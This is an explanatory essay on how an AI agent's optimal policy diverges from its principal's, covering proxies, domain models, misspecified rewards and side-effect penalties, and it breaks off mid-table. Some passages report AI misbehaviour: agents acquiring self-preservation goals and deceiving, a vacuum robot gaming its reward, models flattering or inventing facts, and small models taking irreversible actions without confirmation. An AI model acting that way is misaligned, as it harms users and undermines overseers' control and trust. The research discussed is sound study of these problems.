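# How an agent's best policy comes apart from its principal's: unexpected consequences and poor representation of utility

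## What does it mean for an agent's best policy to differ from its principal's?

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. For example, employers are principals and their employees are agents, and shareholders and managers have the same relationship. AI researchers have borrowed these terms for cases where the agent is software, such as when someone tells a software assistant to tidy up a server.

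An agent can reason well and still leave its principal worse off than she needed to be. It picks the action that scores best by the standard it has, given its beliefs about what each action does. But that action may have consequences that the principal, the agent or both did not foresee. The agent may also have received an incomplete or distorted version of her wishes, so that it optimises something other than what she wants.

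Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, illustrate the incomplete wish with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and starved when his food did. We could equally say that Midas failed to foresee what his wish would do to his food. It is hard to say whether unforeseen consequences and badly conveyed wishes are fundamentally the same problem, but a little formal vocabulary is enough to distinguish them in simple cases.

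### Policies, proxies and domain models

A utility function assigns each outcome a number according to how much the principal values it. Hardly anyone can write theirs down in full, so the agent optimises a stand-in for it, called a proxy, which might be a formula, a goal or an instruction.

Researchers commonly use a Markov decision process (MDP) to state what an agent does with its proxy. An MDP describes a problem in which an agent moves from one situation to the next by acting. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) defines an MDP by six parts. The first three are a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, and a starting state. A transition function gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count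 for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards when the agent follows it from the start. An optimal policy is one with the highest value, and there can be more than one.

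Mechergui and Sreedharan divide an MDP into the reward function, which defines what is worth having, and the domain, which defines which actions exist and what they do. A domain model is a person's or machine's set of beliefs about the domain, which may be wrong. The true domain, the principal's model of it and the agent's model of it can therefore all differ.

Now write U for the principal's utility, R for the proxy, W for the world as it is and M for the agent's domain model. Let V(π; U, W) stand for the value of a policy π when U supplies the rewards and W the consequences. Then:

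- πₚ, the principal's best policy, maximises V(π; U, W)
- πₐ, the agent's best policy, maximises V(π; R, M)
- loss = V(πₚ; U, W) − V(πₐ; U, W)

Both terms of the loss use the principal's utility and the real world, regardless of how the agent chose its policy. The comparison is fair because πₚ is the best policy this agent could have carried out. The agent's problem differs from the principal's because it uses R instead of U and M instead of W. If R equals U and M equals W, the loss is zero. Either difference alone can make the loss positive.

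Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, define alignment by the same difference. A policy is aligned to within some tolerance if its value under the human's reward falls short of the best attainable by no more than that tolerance from every state. Exact alignment means a shortfall of zero. They add that a different reward function need not produce a bad policy, because infinitely many reward functions share any given optimal policy. Doubling every reward, for instance, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Their test for a rational agent is whether every policy that is optimal under its reward function is also optimal under the human's. The test covers every such policy because policies can tie. A reward of zero everywhere makes all policies optimal, so the principal has no assurance that the agent will choose a good one.

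### A full disk

Suppose a principal asks an agent to free space on a full disk, and each gigabyte freed is worth one unit of utility to her. Plan A deletes old logs. It frees 40 gigabytes and harms nothing, so its utility is 40. Plan B deletes an archive. It frees 90 gigabytes, but the archive holds records worth 200 to her, so its utility is 90 − 200 = −110. The proxy is the number of gigabytes freed.

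Plan B scores 90 on the proxy and plan A scores 40, so the agent chooses plan B and deletes the archive. Compared with plan A, the principal loses 40 − (−110) = 150. Of this, 110 is damage she would have avoided by not delegating the task, and 40 is the benefit she would have gained from deleting the logs instead.

Leaving the records out of the proxy leads the agent to the worse plan only if they are worth more than 50, because only then does the omission reverse the order of the two plans. If the records had been worth 30, plan B would have had a utility of 60, and the same incomplete proxy would have led the agent to the principal's best plan.

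Why did the agent end up with this choice? At least three different histories lead to it.

Perhaps the principal thought the archive was out of reach, say on a drive the agent could read but not change. Her domain model then did not include plan B, and the most an agent could do in it to free up space was delete the logs. She therefore thought the proxy was safe, and it would have been if her beliefs had been true.

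Perhaps she knew that the agent could delete the archive and included "keep the records" in her message, but software shortened the message on the way and dropped that condition. The agent received only "free as much space as possible".

Or perhaps the agent had her full utility function, including the value of the records, but believed that the archive held only duplicates of files on another machine. It would then expect plan B to lose no records and would value the plan at 90.

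| History | Principal's view of plan B | What the agent optimised | Agent's scores for A and B | Real utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive thought out of reach | Impossible | Gigabytes freed | 40 and 90 | −110 |
| Condition lost on the way | Possible and bad | Gigabytes freed | 40 and 90 | −110 |
| Archive thought to hold duplicates | Possible and bad | Gigabytes freed minus worth of records lost | 40 and 90 | −110 |

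The agent's scores are the same in every row, so someone who saw only those scores and the empty archive folder could not tell which history had taken place.

The lost condition is a case of poor representation. Nobody was wrong about what deleting the archive would do, but the principal's utility was not fully conveyed to the agent. The supposed duplicates are a case of unexpected consequences, because the agent had a false domain model. The archive thought out of reach is also a case of unexpected consequences, but there the principal had the false domain model. This case is the least clear of the three, because the proxy also left out the records, and a fuller proxy would have saved them. But she left them out because of what she believed the agent could do, so the fault began with that belief.

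A fuller proxy is not always available. In a small example from Mechergui and Sreedharan, an agent can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the human supervisor has the two mixed up. Rewards in their set-up attach to actions, and the agent cannot act once it reaches an end state, so the supervisor can only reward pressing a switch. Any reward that looks right to her therefore sends the agent to the unsafe state. A supervisor who could reward the end state itself would avoid this problem, which is some reason to phrase instructions in terms of results where possible.

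### Why the cures differ

The obvious way to fix a bad proxy is to replace it with a better one, in this case gigabytes freed minus the value of any records lost. That objective would have helped the principal whose condition went missing. It would also have helped the principal who thought the archive was out of reach, if she had seen any reason to write it. It would not have helped with the supposed duplicates, because that agent had this objective from the start.

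That agent needed to look inside the archive. Suppose it has the principal's full utility function and believes there is a 20 per cent chance that the archive contains unique records. Deleting the archive without looking has an expected utility of 90 − 0.2 × 200 = 50. Deleting the logs yields 40, so deleting the archive is optimal as long as the chance of unique records is under 25 per cent. If the agent can look first, it deletes the archive when it finds duplicates and the logs when it finds unique records, for an expected utility of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80. Looking therefore raises expected utility by 30 units, and an agent with the right objective would give up as much as that to do it. An agent that optimises only gigabytes would give up nothing, and looking wouldn't help its principal, because plan B scores 90 on that objective whatever the archive contains.

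If the principal holds the false belief, someone has to correct it or make it true by withdrawing the agent's permission to change the archive. Withdrawing permission would have prevented the loss in all three histories. So would requiring her approval for each deletion, provided she remembers what the archive holds. But if the archive contained only duplicates, she would lose 50 units under a ban, getting 40 from the logs instead of the 90 she could have had. Such barriers are attractive mainly when one does not know which fault to expect.

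In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a safety plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction by grouping risks according to the remedies they need. They call it a mistake when an AI system causes harm without knowing that it will, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They call it misalignment when the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. For mistakes, they recommend more capable systems, automatic safety checks on each action, gradual deployment, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. For misalignment, they recommend better oversight during training, plus monitoring and access controls in case the training fails.

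The supposed duplicates are clearly a mistake in this sense. The lost condition is a less clear case, because the agent knew that the archive would be gone but did not know that anybody minded. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) distinguishes these two kinds of ignorance. He imagines an assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what someone wants. The assistant may not know enough about the world to see that an action has a certain side effect, or may see the side effect but not know enough about the person's preferences to realise that it is bad. Christiano calls the assistant aligned in both cases, because he uses the word to describe motives, not knowledge or ability.

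Under Brown and colleagues' definition, an assistant who loses someone 150 units is not aligned, whatever the motive. The two definitions serve different needs and their disagreement is mostly about words, but there is a real difference in how agents treat instructions. Christiano's assistant treats an instruction as a clue to what the person wants, and would ask about the archive if in doubt. The disk agent with the lost condition treats "free as much space as possible" as its whole purpose, so it has no reason to ask about the archive. It is not aligned under Christiano's definition, because it is not trying to do what she wants.

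### The economists' version of the problem

In the economics paper *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) describe an agency relationship as a contract in which a principal engages someone to perform a service and gives them some authority to make decisions. If both parties maximise their own utility, they write, there is good reason to expect that the agent will not always act in the principal's best interests. To reduce this divergence, the principal can spend money on monitoring, and the agent can spend money on guarantees of good conduct, which they call bonding. Some divergence usually remains after both have done what is worthwhile, and they call its cost to the principal the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and the residual loss.

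Their residual loss is closely related to the loss in the disk example, but the loss defined earlier measures only what goes wrong under a given policy and leaves out what it would take to prevent it. If the principal could give up 10 units to review the agent's plan and veto the deletion, an economist would record agency costs of 10, not 150.

Much of the theory concerns what the principal cannot see. Under moral hazard she cannot observe the agent's actions, and under adverse selection the agent knows something about itself, such as its ability, that she does not. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives an example of moral hazard. An employer hires someone to work a goldmine and cannot tell hard work from shirking. Hard work brings a two-thirds chance of gold worth $2,000 and a one-third chance of gold worth $500,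 and shirking reverses these odds. An employee on a fixed wage gains nothing from working hard and so shirks. The employer therefore pays the lowest possible wage, zero, and expects a profit of $1,000. In this example, a $100 bonus for finding the $2,000 of gold is enough to make hard work worthwhile for the employee, and the employer's expected profit rises to about $1,433 after paying the bonus.

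The bonus works because the employee likes money and dislikes digging. The agent in the disk example had no such preferences. It was not shirking, and no payment would have made it spare the archive. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recasts the task as a game in which a robot earns the human's reward without at first knowing what that reward is. The agents in economic models are people with desires of their own, but in AI, they argue, misalignment comes entirely from the information gap between principal and agent, because people who could state the correct reward function could program it in. Their example of an incorrect one rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. Without any desire to cheat, the robot has an optimal policy of dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again, over and over.

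This is right about the lost condition, but it must be read more broadly to cover the supposed duplicates, where the principal lost 150 units even though the correct utility function was in place. The missing information there was a fact about an archive, and the principal may not have known it either, in which case there was no information gap between the two parties. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, leaves more room for such cases by treating objectives and information as separate dimensions, so that an agent with a perfect objective can still fail its principal. A further dimension is whose interests count, which an example with a single principal leaves out. LaCroix observes that in economics, conflicting goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. With full information, a contract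 can in theory get a selfish agent to act as the principal wants, while without it even an agent who shares her goals can do what she does not want. LaCroix agrees with the 2016 paper that an AI agent initially has no values of its own, but holds that a badly specified objective is enough by itself to cause trouble.

According to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), economists and lawyers gave up decades ago on writing complete contracts, which would fix the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts leave gaps because nobody can think of everything, drafting takes effort, and some conditions are impossible to describe clearly or to verify. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, and the paper concludes that misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable. Some gaps are sensible. A principal who puts the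 chance that the agent can reach her archive at one in a hundred faces an expected loss of 1.5 units from not mentioning it, and may reasonably decide that an extra clause is not worth the effort. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where there are too many possible situations to cover and complex human values are also hard to turn into a reward function.

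Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also qualify the claim that AI agents have no interests that conflict with ours. An AI system and its designer share a goal in principle, since the designer chooses it. But once training has begun with a reward function that differs from what the designer wants, each may do well by its own measure at the other's expense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such a system weakly strategic. A system can be weakly strategic without hidden ambitions if it pursues a proxy with some competence.

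Rauba and colleagues go further, arguing that agents built on language models can acquire goals that nobody gave them, including self-preservation, and may deceive people in pursuit of those goals. If so, the economists' tools of monitoring, screening and incentives apply to AI more literally than the 2016 contrast suggests. The evidence they cite includes experiments in simulated settings where a model learned that it was about to be replaced. Such experiments can show that this conflict is possible, but they are weak evidence of how common it is in ordinary work. The definition of loss holds either way, because R stands for whatever the agent in fact optimises, whether a programmer wrote it or training produced it.

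Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, searched the economic theory for insight into AI accidents and found that the vast majority of models assume a principal who knows every action open to the agent, though she may not see which one it takes. Most of these models therefore leave out the principal who thought her archive was out of reach. A few economists have modelled this kind of unawareness, but Carlier and Davidson doubt that such models teach much, because the harm follows almost directly from the assumption that she overlooked something, and the real uncertainty is about what people overlook. One commenter on their essay objected that the conclusions of the supply and demand model also follow pretty directly from its assumptions, and economists still find it useful.

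## How do mistaken beliefs about an agent's actions lead to unwanted results?

Most economic models of delegation assume that the principal knows every action her agent can take. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that studies how to choose sequences of actions, often drop this assumption. Some have worked out how the principal's mistaken beliefs about those actions lead to errors in the objective she gives the agent.

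*Human-aware AI* (Sreedharan, 2023) describes a principal who predicts what an agent would do with an objective and issues the objective if she likes the predicted result. She bases the prediction on her beliefs about what the agent can do, what each action leads to and how well the agent plans. The agent then plans with its own model and reasoning, either of which may differ from her beliefs.

In Sreedharan's example, a user asks a robot to make a cup of tea. The tea bags she likes are on a shelf next to the robot, and some poor ones are in the next room. She assumes the robot can reach the shelf, so she sees no need to say which to use. But the robot can't reach it without help, so it uses the poor ones. Her request would have been good enough if she had been right about what the robot could do.

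A user can wrongly predict an agent's actions and still get the result she wants. In another version of the example, the robot cannot safely handle a kettle, so it pours cold water over the tea bag and then microwaves the cup. The user is surprised but gets her tea, so she needs only an explanation. Sreedharan therefore defines the alignment problem by outcomes. The agent should bring about the results the user expected, whatever actions it takes to do so.

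### Knowledge, inference and vocabulary

Sreedharan names three asymmetries between a person and an AI agent that can lead the agent to act differently from what she expects. One is an asymmetry in knowledge, where her beliefs about the task differ from the agent's model. She may misjudge the agent's abilities, as with the shelf, or be wrong about the current state of the world.

An asymmetry in inference is a difference in how the principal and the agent reason from what they know. Someone can know all the rules of chess and still fail to predict a strong program's next move. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) makes the same point about planning, where a person with access to the exact model may still be unable to judge whether the robot's plan is valid or optimal. If the agent is instead the weaker reasoner, a principal who counts on it to find the sensible plan will be disappointed.

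An asymmetry in vocabulary means that the user and the robot represent the task in different terms. If the robot cannot distinguish good tea bags from poor ones, the user cannot communicate her wish for good ones, even if she knows the difference matters and predicts that the tea will be bad. This is therefore a case of poor representation, unless she wrongly assumes that the robot draws the same distinctions as she does.

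Sreedharan wrote in 2023 that there was a clear lack of alignment methods for differences in inference and vocabulary. The formal work is most developed for differences in knowledge.

### Expectation alignment

Mechergui and Sreedharan call their formal version of this process expectation alignment. It uses two domains. The human domain contains the principal's beliefs about what the robot (here, any AI agent) can do and what its actions lead to. The robot domain is the one the robot plans with. Both have the same states and starting state, but their actions, transition probabilities and discount factors can differ.

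The principal begins with expectations about which states the robot will visit. Each expectation consists of a set of states, a relation such as "at most" or "equal to", and a number between 0 and 1 that limits how often the robot may be in those states. The limit applies to a discounted frequency, which gives earlier visits more weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that leaves its starting state after one step and then stays in its dock forever has a frequency of 0.1 for the start and 0.9 for the dock. The principal can forbid a state by requiring a frequency of zero, or demand a visit by requiring a frequency above zero.

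She then looks for a reward function that will produce what she expects. Three definitions follow:

- A reward is human-sufficient if every policy she thinks the robot might choose under it would meet all her expectations in the human domain.
- A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for it in the robot domain breaks at least one expectation.
- A policy is expectation-aligned if it meets all her expectations in the robot domain.

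In this sense, a misspecified reward is one that the principal has checked and found correct. The principal who thought her archive was out of reach fits the definition. In her domain no action deletes the archive, so every policy meets her expectation that it survives, and "gigabytes freed" is human-sufficient. In the robot domain, the optimal policy for that reward deletes the archive. The principal whose message lost a condition in transmission does not fit, because Mechergui and Sreedharan set aside errors in transcribing or communicating a reward.

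The paper gives two reasons for sending the robot a reward rather than the principal's expectations themselves. First, a short piece of code can define a reward over more states than anyone could list. Second, the principal may leave out states she believes impossible, such as the robot jumping onto the table, in which case a list of her expectations would have the same gap as the reward.

### Is there a "true" reward?

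Mechergui and Sreedharan prove in Theorem 1 that for some pairs of domains and some expectations, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. Their proof uses the supervisor from the previous section who has the safe and unsafe switches mixed up.

Let *a* be the reward for pressing the switch she believes is safe, and *b* the reward for pressing the other, which really is safe. She will accept a reward function only if *a* is larger than *b*, or at least equal to it if she expects the robot to break ties her way. But the robot is certain to press the safe switch only if *b* is larger than *a*, so no reward function meets both conditions. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense to speak of one true reward function for both domains, since any that worked would look wrong to her.

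The argument works only because the robot cannot act in an end state, so only pressing a switch can be rewarded. But the framework calculates how often the robot is in a state by adding up the frequencies of the actions it takes there. An end state without actions would therefore always have a frequency of zero, and no policy could meet the expectation of reaching the safe end state. For a policy to meet it, that state needs at least one action, such as waiting.

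But then the supervisor could give a reward of 1 for waiting in the safe state and 0 for anything else. She predicts that the robot will press the switch she believes is safe, and she approves. The robot knows the wiring, so it presses the other switch and ends up in the safe state. This reward is human-sufficient and not misspecified, so the example does not prove the theorem. In their experiments, Mechergui and Sreedharan attach rewards to states alone, which would also have led the robot to the safe state.

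The theorem is still true, but showing this requires a different example. Suppose an agent can send parcels by a slow or a fast route. The principal expects at least 50 per cent of the parcels to arrive intact and at most 15 per cent to break.

| | Slow route: intact, broken, returned | Fast route: intact, broken, returned |
|---|---|---|
| Human domain | 60%, 10%, 30% | 80%, 20%, 0% |
| Robot domain | 40%, 0%, 60% | 60%, 10%, 30% |

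Only the slow route meets both limits in the human domain, and only the fast route does in the robot domain. Suppose the principal pays 1 for an intact parcel and deducts 3 for a broken one. By her figures, the slow route earns 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 per parcel and the fast route earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so she is satisfied that the payments favour the slow route. In fact, the slow route earns 0.4 and the fast route earns 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The agent therefore takes the slow route, and 60 per cent of the parcels come back.

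Changing the reward values won't help her. In both domains, switching from the slow route to the fast one means 20 more intact parcels, 10 more broken ones and 30 fewer returns per hundred. Any reward based on routes and results must therefore give the switch the same value in both domains, but she needs one that discourages it in one domain and encourages it in the other.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already proved a related result for tasks that a designer sets in several environments. Each environment can have a suitable reward of its own even when no single reward suits them all.

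The parcel principal has no true reward, mainly because she thinks in terms of limits. If she gave each intact parcel a fixed positive value and each broken one a fixed negative value, she would want the same route in both domains, and those values would be her true reward in either. The theorem is a problem for the many people who set targets and ceilings, but not for a principal whose utility function covers results. Her beliefs about the robot may be wrong, but they do not change what the results are worth to her.

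Searching for a reward that works in both domains would also be the wrong way to find the true one. Suppose the reward can depend on both the route and the result, and the principal gives 1 for every parcel sent by the slow route and 10 for every parcel that comes back from the fast one. She believes that the fast route never returns parcels, so she predicts that the agent will choose the slow one. In fact 30 per cent of fast parcels come back, so the fast route yields an average of 3 per parcel, and the agent takes it and meets both her limits. The reward works in both domains, although she does not want parcels returned.

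### What the principal cannot see from her own model

In the switch example, only the reward for reaching the safe state works, but in practice the supervisor has no way to tell it apart from the reward for pressing the switch. She believes that pressing the switch always leads to the safe state, so she expects both rewards to be 1 for the same action.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) calls this relation S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. Two rewards are related in this way if they have the same expected value for every action in every state, given how likely each action is to lead to each next state. The relation therefore holds only for particular transition probabilities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that if the transitions differ in enough places,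 two rewards that are equivalent in one domain can differ almost without limit in another. The result concerns machines that learn rewards from data, but the supervisor has the same problem when she tests a reward against her own predictions, because her test cannot distinguish the reward that will work from the one that will fail.

Rewarding only results, and never actions, would have prevented her problem here, but it is not always enough. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou et al., 2025) studies agents that earn reward only for reaching a goal state. In its example, a tourist asks for a plan to get to an art museum. She doesn't know that the city has a metro, and she expects to walk past certain landmarks on the way. The agent plans a metro journey, and she arrives without having seen the landmarks.

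Tulli and colleagues call a state a bottleneck if every path to the goal passes through it. The landmarks are bottlenecks in the tourist's model but not in the agent's. She wanted to see them but had no reason to ask, because she thought she would see them anyway.

A suitable reward does exist in this case. If the agent records which landmarks it has passed, it can be rewarded only for reaching the museum after all of them, and Tulli and colleagues construct such rewards. But the tourist would never have written one, because the extra condition is redundant in her model. Like the principal with the archive, she left out a condition because she wrongly thought it was impossible to break.

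A true reward often exists, at least for principals who care about results in a consistent way. The remaining objection seems to be that a principal with false beliefs may write down the wrong one. Checking her work against those same beliefs will not reveal the error.

### Tea without water

In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) remove rewards and chance from the problem to test whether the real difficulty is reward functions, which people find hard to write. In their planning model, a state is the set of facts that are true. An action has preconditions and makes some facts true and others false. A goal is a set of facts, and a plan achieves the goal if they are all true at the end.

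Their user also wants tea, and her stated goal is only that tea has been made. The robot's easiest plan uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the kitchen cupboard. Her full goal includes good leaves, but she may have forgotten to mention them, or she may not have thought that anyone would use the others.

A stated goal is misaligned, by their definition, if the robot has some sequence of actions that achieves the stated goal but not the full one. Nearly any everyday request is misaligned by this standard, because it counts every possible sequence, including those the robot would never choose. For example, a robot asked to make tea could make it and also flood the kitchen. The later definition of a misspecified reward considers only optimal policies, which is closer to what a user needs to worry about.

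The robot uses the user's beliefs about it to work out what she meant. Mechergui and Sreedharan call this problem human-aware goal alignment. The robot has its own domain model, the user's stated goal, a copy of her beliefs about the robot, and a plan she thinks it could follow. In the example, that plan is to fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves from the cupboard and make tea. She does not know that the robot cannot climb ladders.

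Although the plan is useless as an instruction, it is evidence of what the user wants. The robot can simulate it in the user's model to find the end state she expects. This state contains everything in her full goal, along with incidental facts, such as that the robot used a ladder. Her full goal must therefore include at least what she asked for and at most what she expects. If the robot can find its own way to make all the expected facts true, it doesn't need to ask her anything. Otherwise it has to find out which of them matter.

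Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that the obvious question, "Is that all you need?", is bound to fail. The user would never think to specify that tea should contain water, because she can't imagine making it any other way. But people can recognise a requirement they would not have listed, so she can easily answer if the robot asks whether she would mind tea made without water.

They tried this on 25 standard planning problems. In each, they deleted a random fact from the stated goal. They also deleted some preconditions and side effects of actions from the simulated user's model, so she tended to overestimate what the robot could do. In 13 of the problems, the robot could reach everything she expected and asked no questions. The hardest problem took an average of 29.3 questions out of a possible 55, far more than most people would tolerate for a household chore. The tea example took 4.2 out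 of a possible 8.

The method requires the robot to know the user's beliefs about it, which is a strong assumption. Mechergui and Sreedharan's later query algorithm for expectation alignment, which handles rewards and chance, makes the same assumption. Still, the user makes the same mistake even when she only has to name a goal, so the problem is not just one of specifying rewards.

### Agents that misjudge their own actions

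In these examples, the robot domain was accurate and only the principal was mistaken. Agents also misjudge the effects of their own actions, like the agent that mistook an archive of unique records for duplicates.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a general definition of misspecified models from economic theory. Each action has a true probability of leading to each consequence. The agent does not know these probabilities, but it has a set of models it can represent. It settles on the models that best fit the data its own actions produce, then takes the action with the highest expected utility under those models. The agent's models are misspecified if, for some action, even the closest one differs from the true probabilities.

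Misspecification is worse than uncertainty. An agent that sees a 20 per cent chance that an archive holds unique records can open it and find out. If archives are duplicates in every model the agent can represent, it sees no reason to look. And if it always deletes archives unopened, it never finds the evidence against doing so. Xu and colleagues call an action an equilibrium if it produces data that supports the beliefs that justify it. Their experiments on six language models concern flattery, made-up facts and deception.

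*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examines more mundane consequences in a simulated office, where a language model can use 18 tools for contacts, calendar, email and tasks. Each tool has a hidden label for its effect. A "pure" tool only computes something, a "read" tool looks something up, a "write" tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a "destructive" tool does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as destructive because the sender can't undo it once the recipients have read it.

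The model's instructions require it to confirm with the user before any irreversible action. But the model sees only each tool's name, description and parameters, so it must infer which actions are irreversible. A program then replays every call against the hidden labels and counts the violations.

Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about 4 billion parameters, made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks. It requested confirmation before about two-thirds of deletions but rarely before sending. It also changed something unrelated to the request in 10 per cent of tasks. After Kovalenko and Redchych trained it further on worked examples from the same office, its success rate rose from 53 to 99 per cent and the violations disappeared.

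The figure of 94 is a count of broken rules, and some of those calls may have done no harm. A user who asks an assistant to send an email may well consider the request enough permission to send it.

Kovalenko and Redchych then moved the model to an online shop with 17 tools it had never seen, to test whether it had learned about the effects of actions or only about the tools used in training. The destructive actions in the shop were paying for an order, cancelling one and requesting a refund, all of which cost money.

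| Version of Qwen3-4B | Success in the shop | Unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74% | 7 |
| Trained in the office | 83% | 24 |
| Trained in the office, with effect labels visible | 84% | 19 |
| Trained in the office, with extra practice at declining when no tool fits | 74% | 64 |

Training made the model better at shopping but more careless with money. The versions trained without visible labels or extra practice at declining each paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 tasks that involved a purchase.

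Ignorance of what the tools do seems to explain this only in part. The original model usually asked before spending money, even without labels, and office training is unlikely to have removed its knowledge that orders cost money. If ignorance were the whole explanation, adding labels should have solved the problem, but the count fell only from 24 to 19, and the difference in violations per task was not statistically significant. Even this small improvement may not be due to the labels, because the version with labels had also been trained with renamed tools. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the model had tied the habit of confirming to the office tools' names rather than their effects.

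Other failures look more like missing knowledge, but of the situation rather than the tool. In a harder set of office tasks, some requests named a contact by a first name that two people shared. No version of the model ever asked which one the user meant, and one trained version invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 such tasks. It also deleted the wrong one of two events with the same title in 12 of 29 tasks, and replied to someone who had never written in 29 of 47. This version could use the calendar and the mailbox well, but it did not know what a particular call would do in a particular case and did not check.

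Kovalenko and Redchych tested only models that are tiny by current standards, with at most 4 billion parameters, so these rates cannot be applied to leading systems. But larger models make related mistakes. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Li, who gave frontier agents tasks in which the outcome of a first attempt was still pending or the same request arrived twice. The agents repeated the action in 56 to 74 per cent of episodes, which in real use could mean a second payment or a duplicate order.

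Labels are a weak remedy for now. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a provider label a tool as destructive or as safe to repeat, but Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 tools that found these labels too coarse to show what a call does. Li had more success with changing the tools. Adding idempotency keys, which are tags that let the receiving system recognise a repeated request and ignore it, cut duplicated actions from 28 to 4 per cent. With a key in place, an agent that wrongly believes its first payment failed can try again without charging the user twice.

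## Why does an agent cause harm that its objective never mentions?

An agent that knows exactly what its actions do can still cause harm if its objective leaves out something the principal values. Many objectives amount to a weighted sum. The agent multiplies each feature of an outcome, such as gigabytes freed or minutes taken, by a weight and adds up the results. An omitted feature has a weight of zero, so the agent will give up any amount of it for the smallest increase in the total.

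The disk agent, which chose to free 90 gigabytes by deleting the archive rather than 40 by deleting the logs, would have done the same if the records had been worth 200 million, or if the archive had freed only 41 gigabytes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have proved how far such trades can go under certain conditions. If the archive had freed 39 gigabytes, the agent would have left it alone, because a weight of zero on the records gives the agent no reason in itself to destroy them. Things are at risk when they stand in the way of something the objective includes, or when the agent can turn them into it.

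Researchers call such harm a negative side effect. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, count only side effects that would remain even if the agent found an optimal policy for its reward, which excludes mistakes it makes while learning. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, focus instead on agents whose models omit parts of the environment. A robot may break a vase because vases are missing from its reward or from its domain model. Most proposed remedies address the reward, and they depend on the agent correctly predicting the effects of its actions.

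### From Asimov to the vase

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, took up Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. They warned that society would reject autonomous agents without a credible way to make them safe. Their planning method used two kinds of constraint, which protected only the conditions someone had thought to list. A "dont-disturb" constraint protected a condition and took priority over the agent's goals. A "restore" constraint required the agent to put a condition back, but it did not override the goals.

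The standard example today comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and it will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. The designer can add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and she is unlikely to think of everything. Her actual goal is closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

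Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change in general, for two reasons. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to be bad than good. Side effects are also more alike than tasks are. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over the furniture.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalising an agent's potential for influence, so that a cleaning robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. The best-known measure of influence is empowerment, which is roughly how much information an agent's choice of actions can carry about what happens next. Empowerment is a poor fit because a button that cuts the power to a million houses gives the agent only one bit of it, since the agent can only press the button or not. An agent penalised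 for empowerment might also smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

### Putting a price on change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form of an impact penalty:

total reward = task reward − β × d(s, b)

Here *s* is the current state, *b* is a baseline state, and *d* measures how far apart they are. The coefficient β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The penalty should be high enough that a robot walks around a vase, but low enough that it still breaks eggs when someone asks for an omelette.

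A simple deviation penalty is based on how hard it would be to return to the baseline. Once the agent has done something irreversible, it can't return, so the penalty is already at its maximum. For example, a robot that has broken an egg would get no additional penalty for setting fire to the kitchen.

Relative reachability avoids this by counting how many states the agent has made harder to reach:

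d(s, b) = (1/N) × the sum over all states x of max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

N is the number of states, and R(s, x) is the reachability of state x from s. In the simplest version, without chance or discounting, R is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it cannot. With discounting, R is lower for states that take longer to reach.

Consider a robot on a grid of six squares:

| Empty | Empty | Empty |
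|---|---|---|
| **Robot** | **Vase** | **Goal** |

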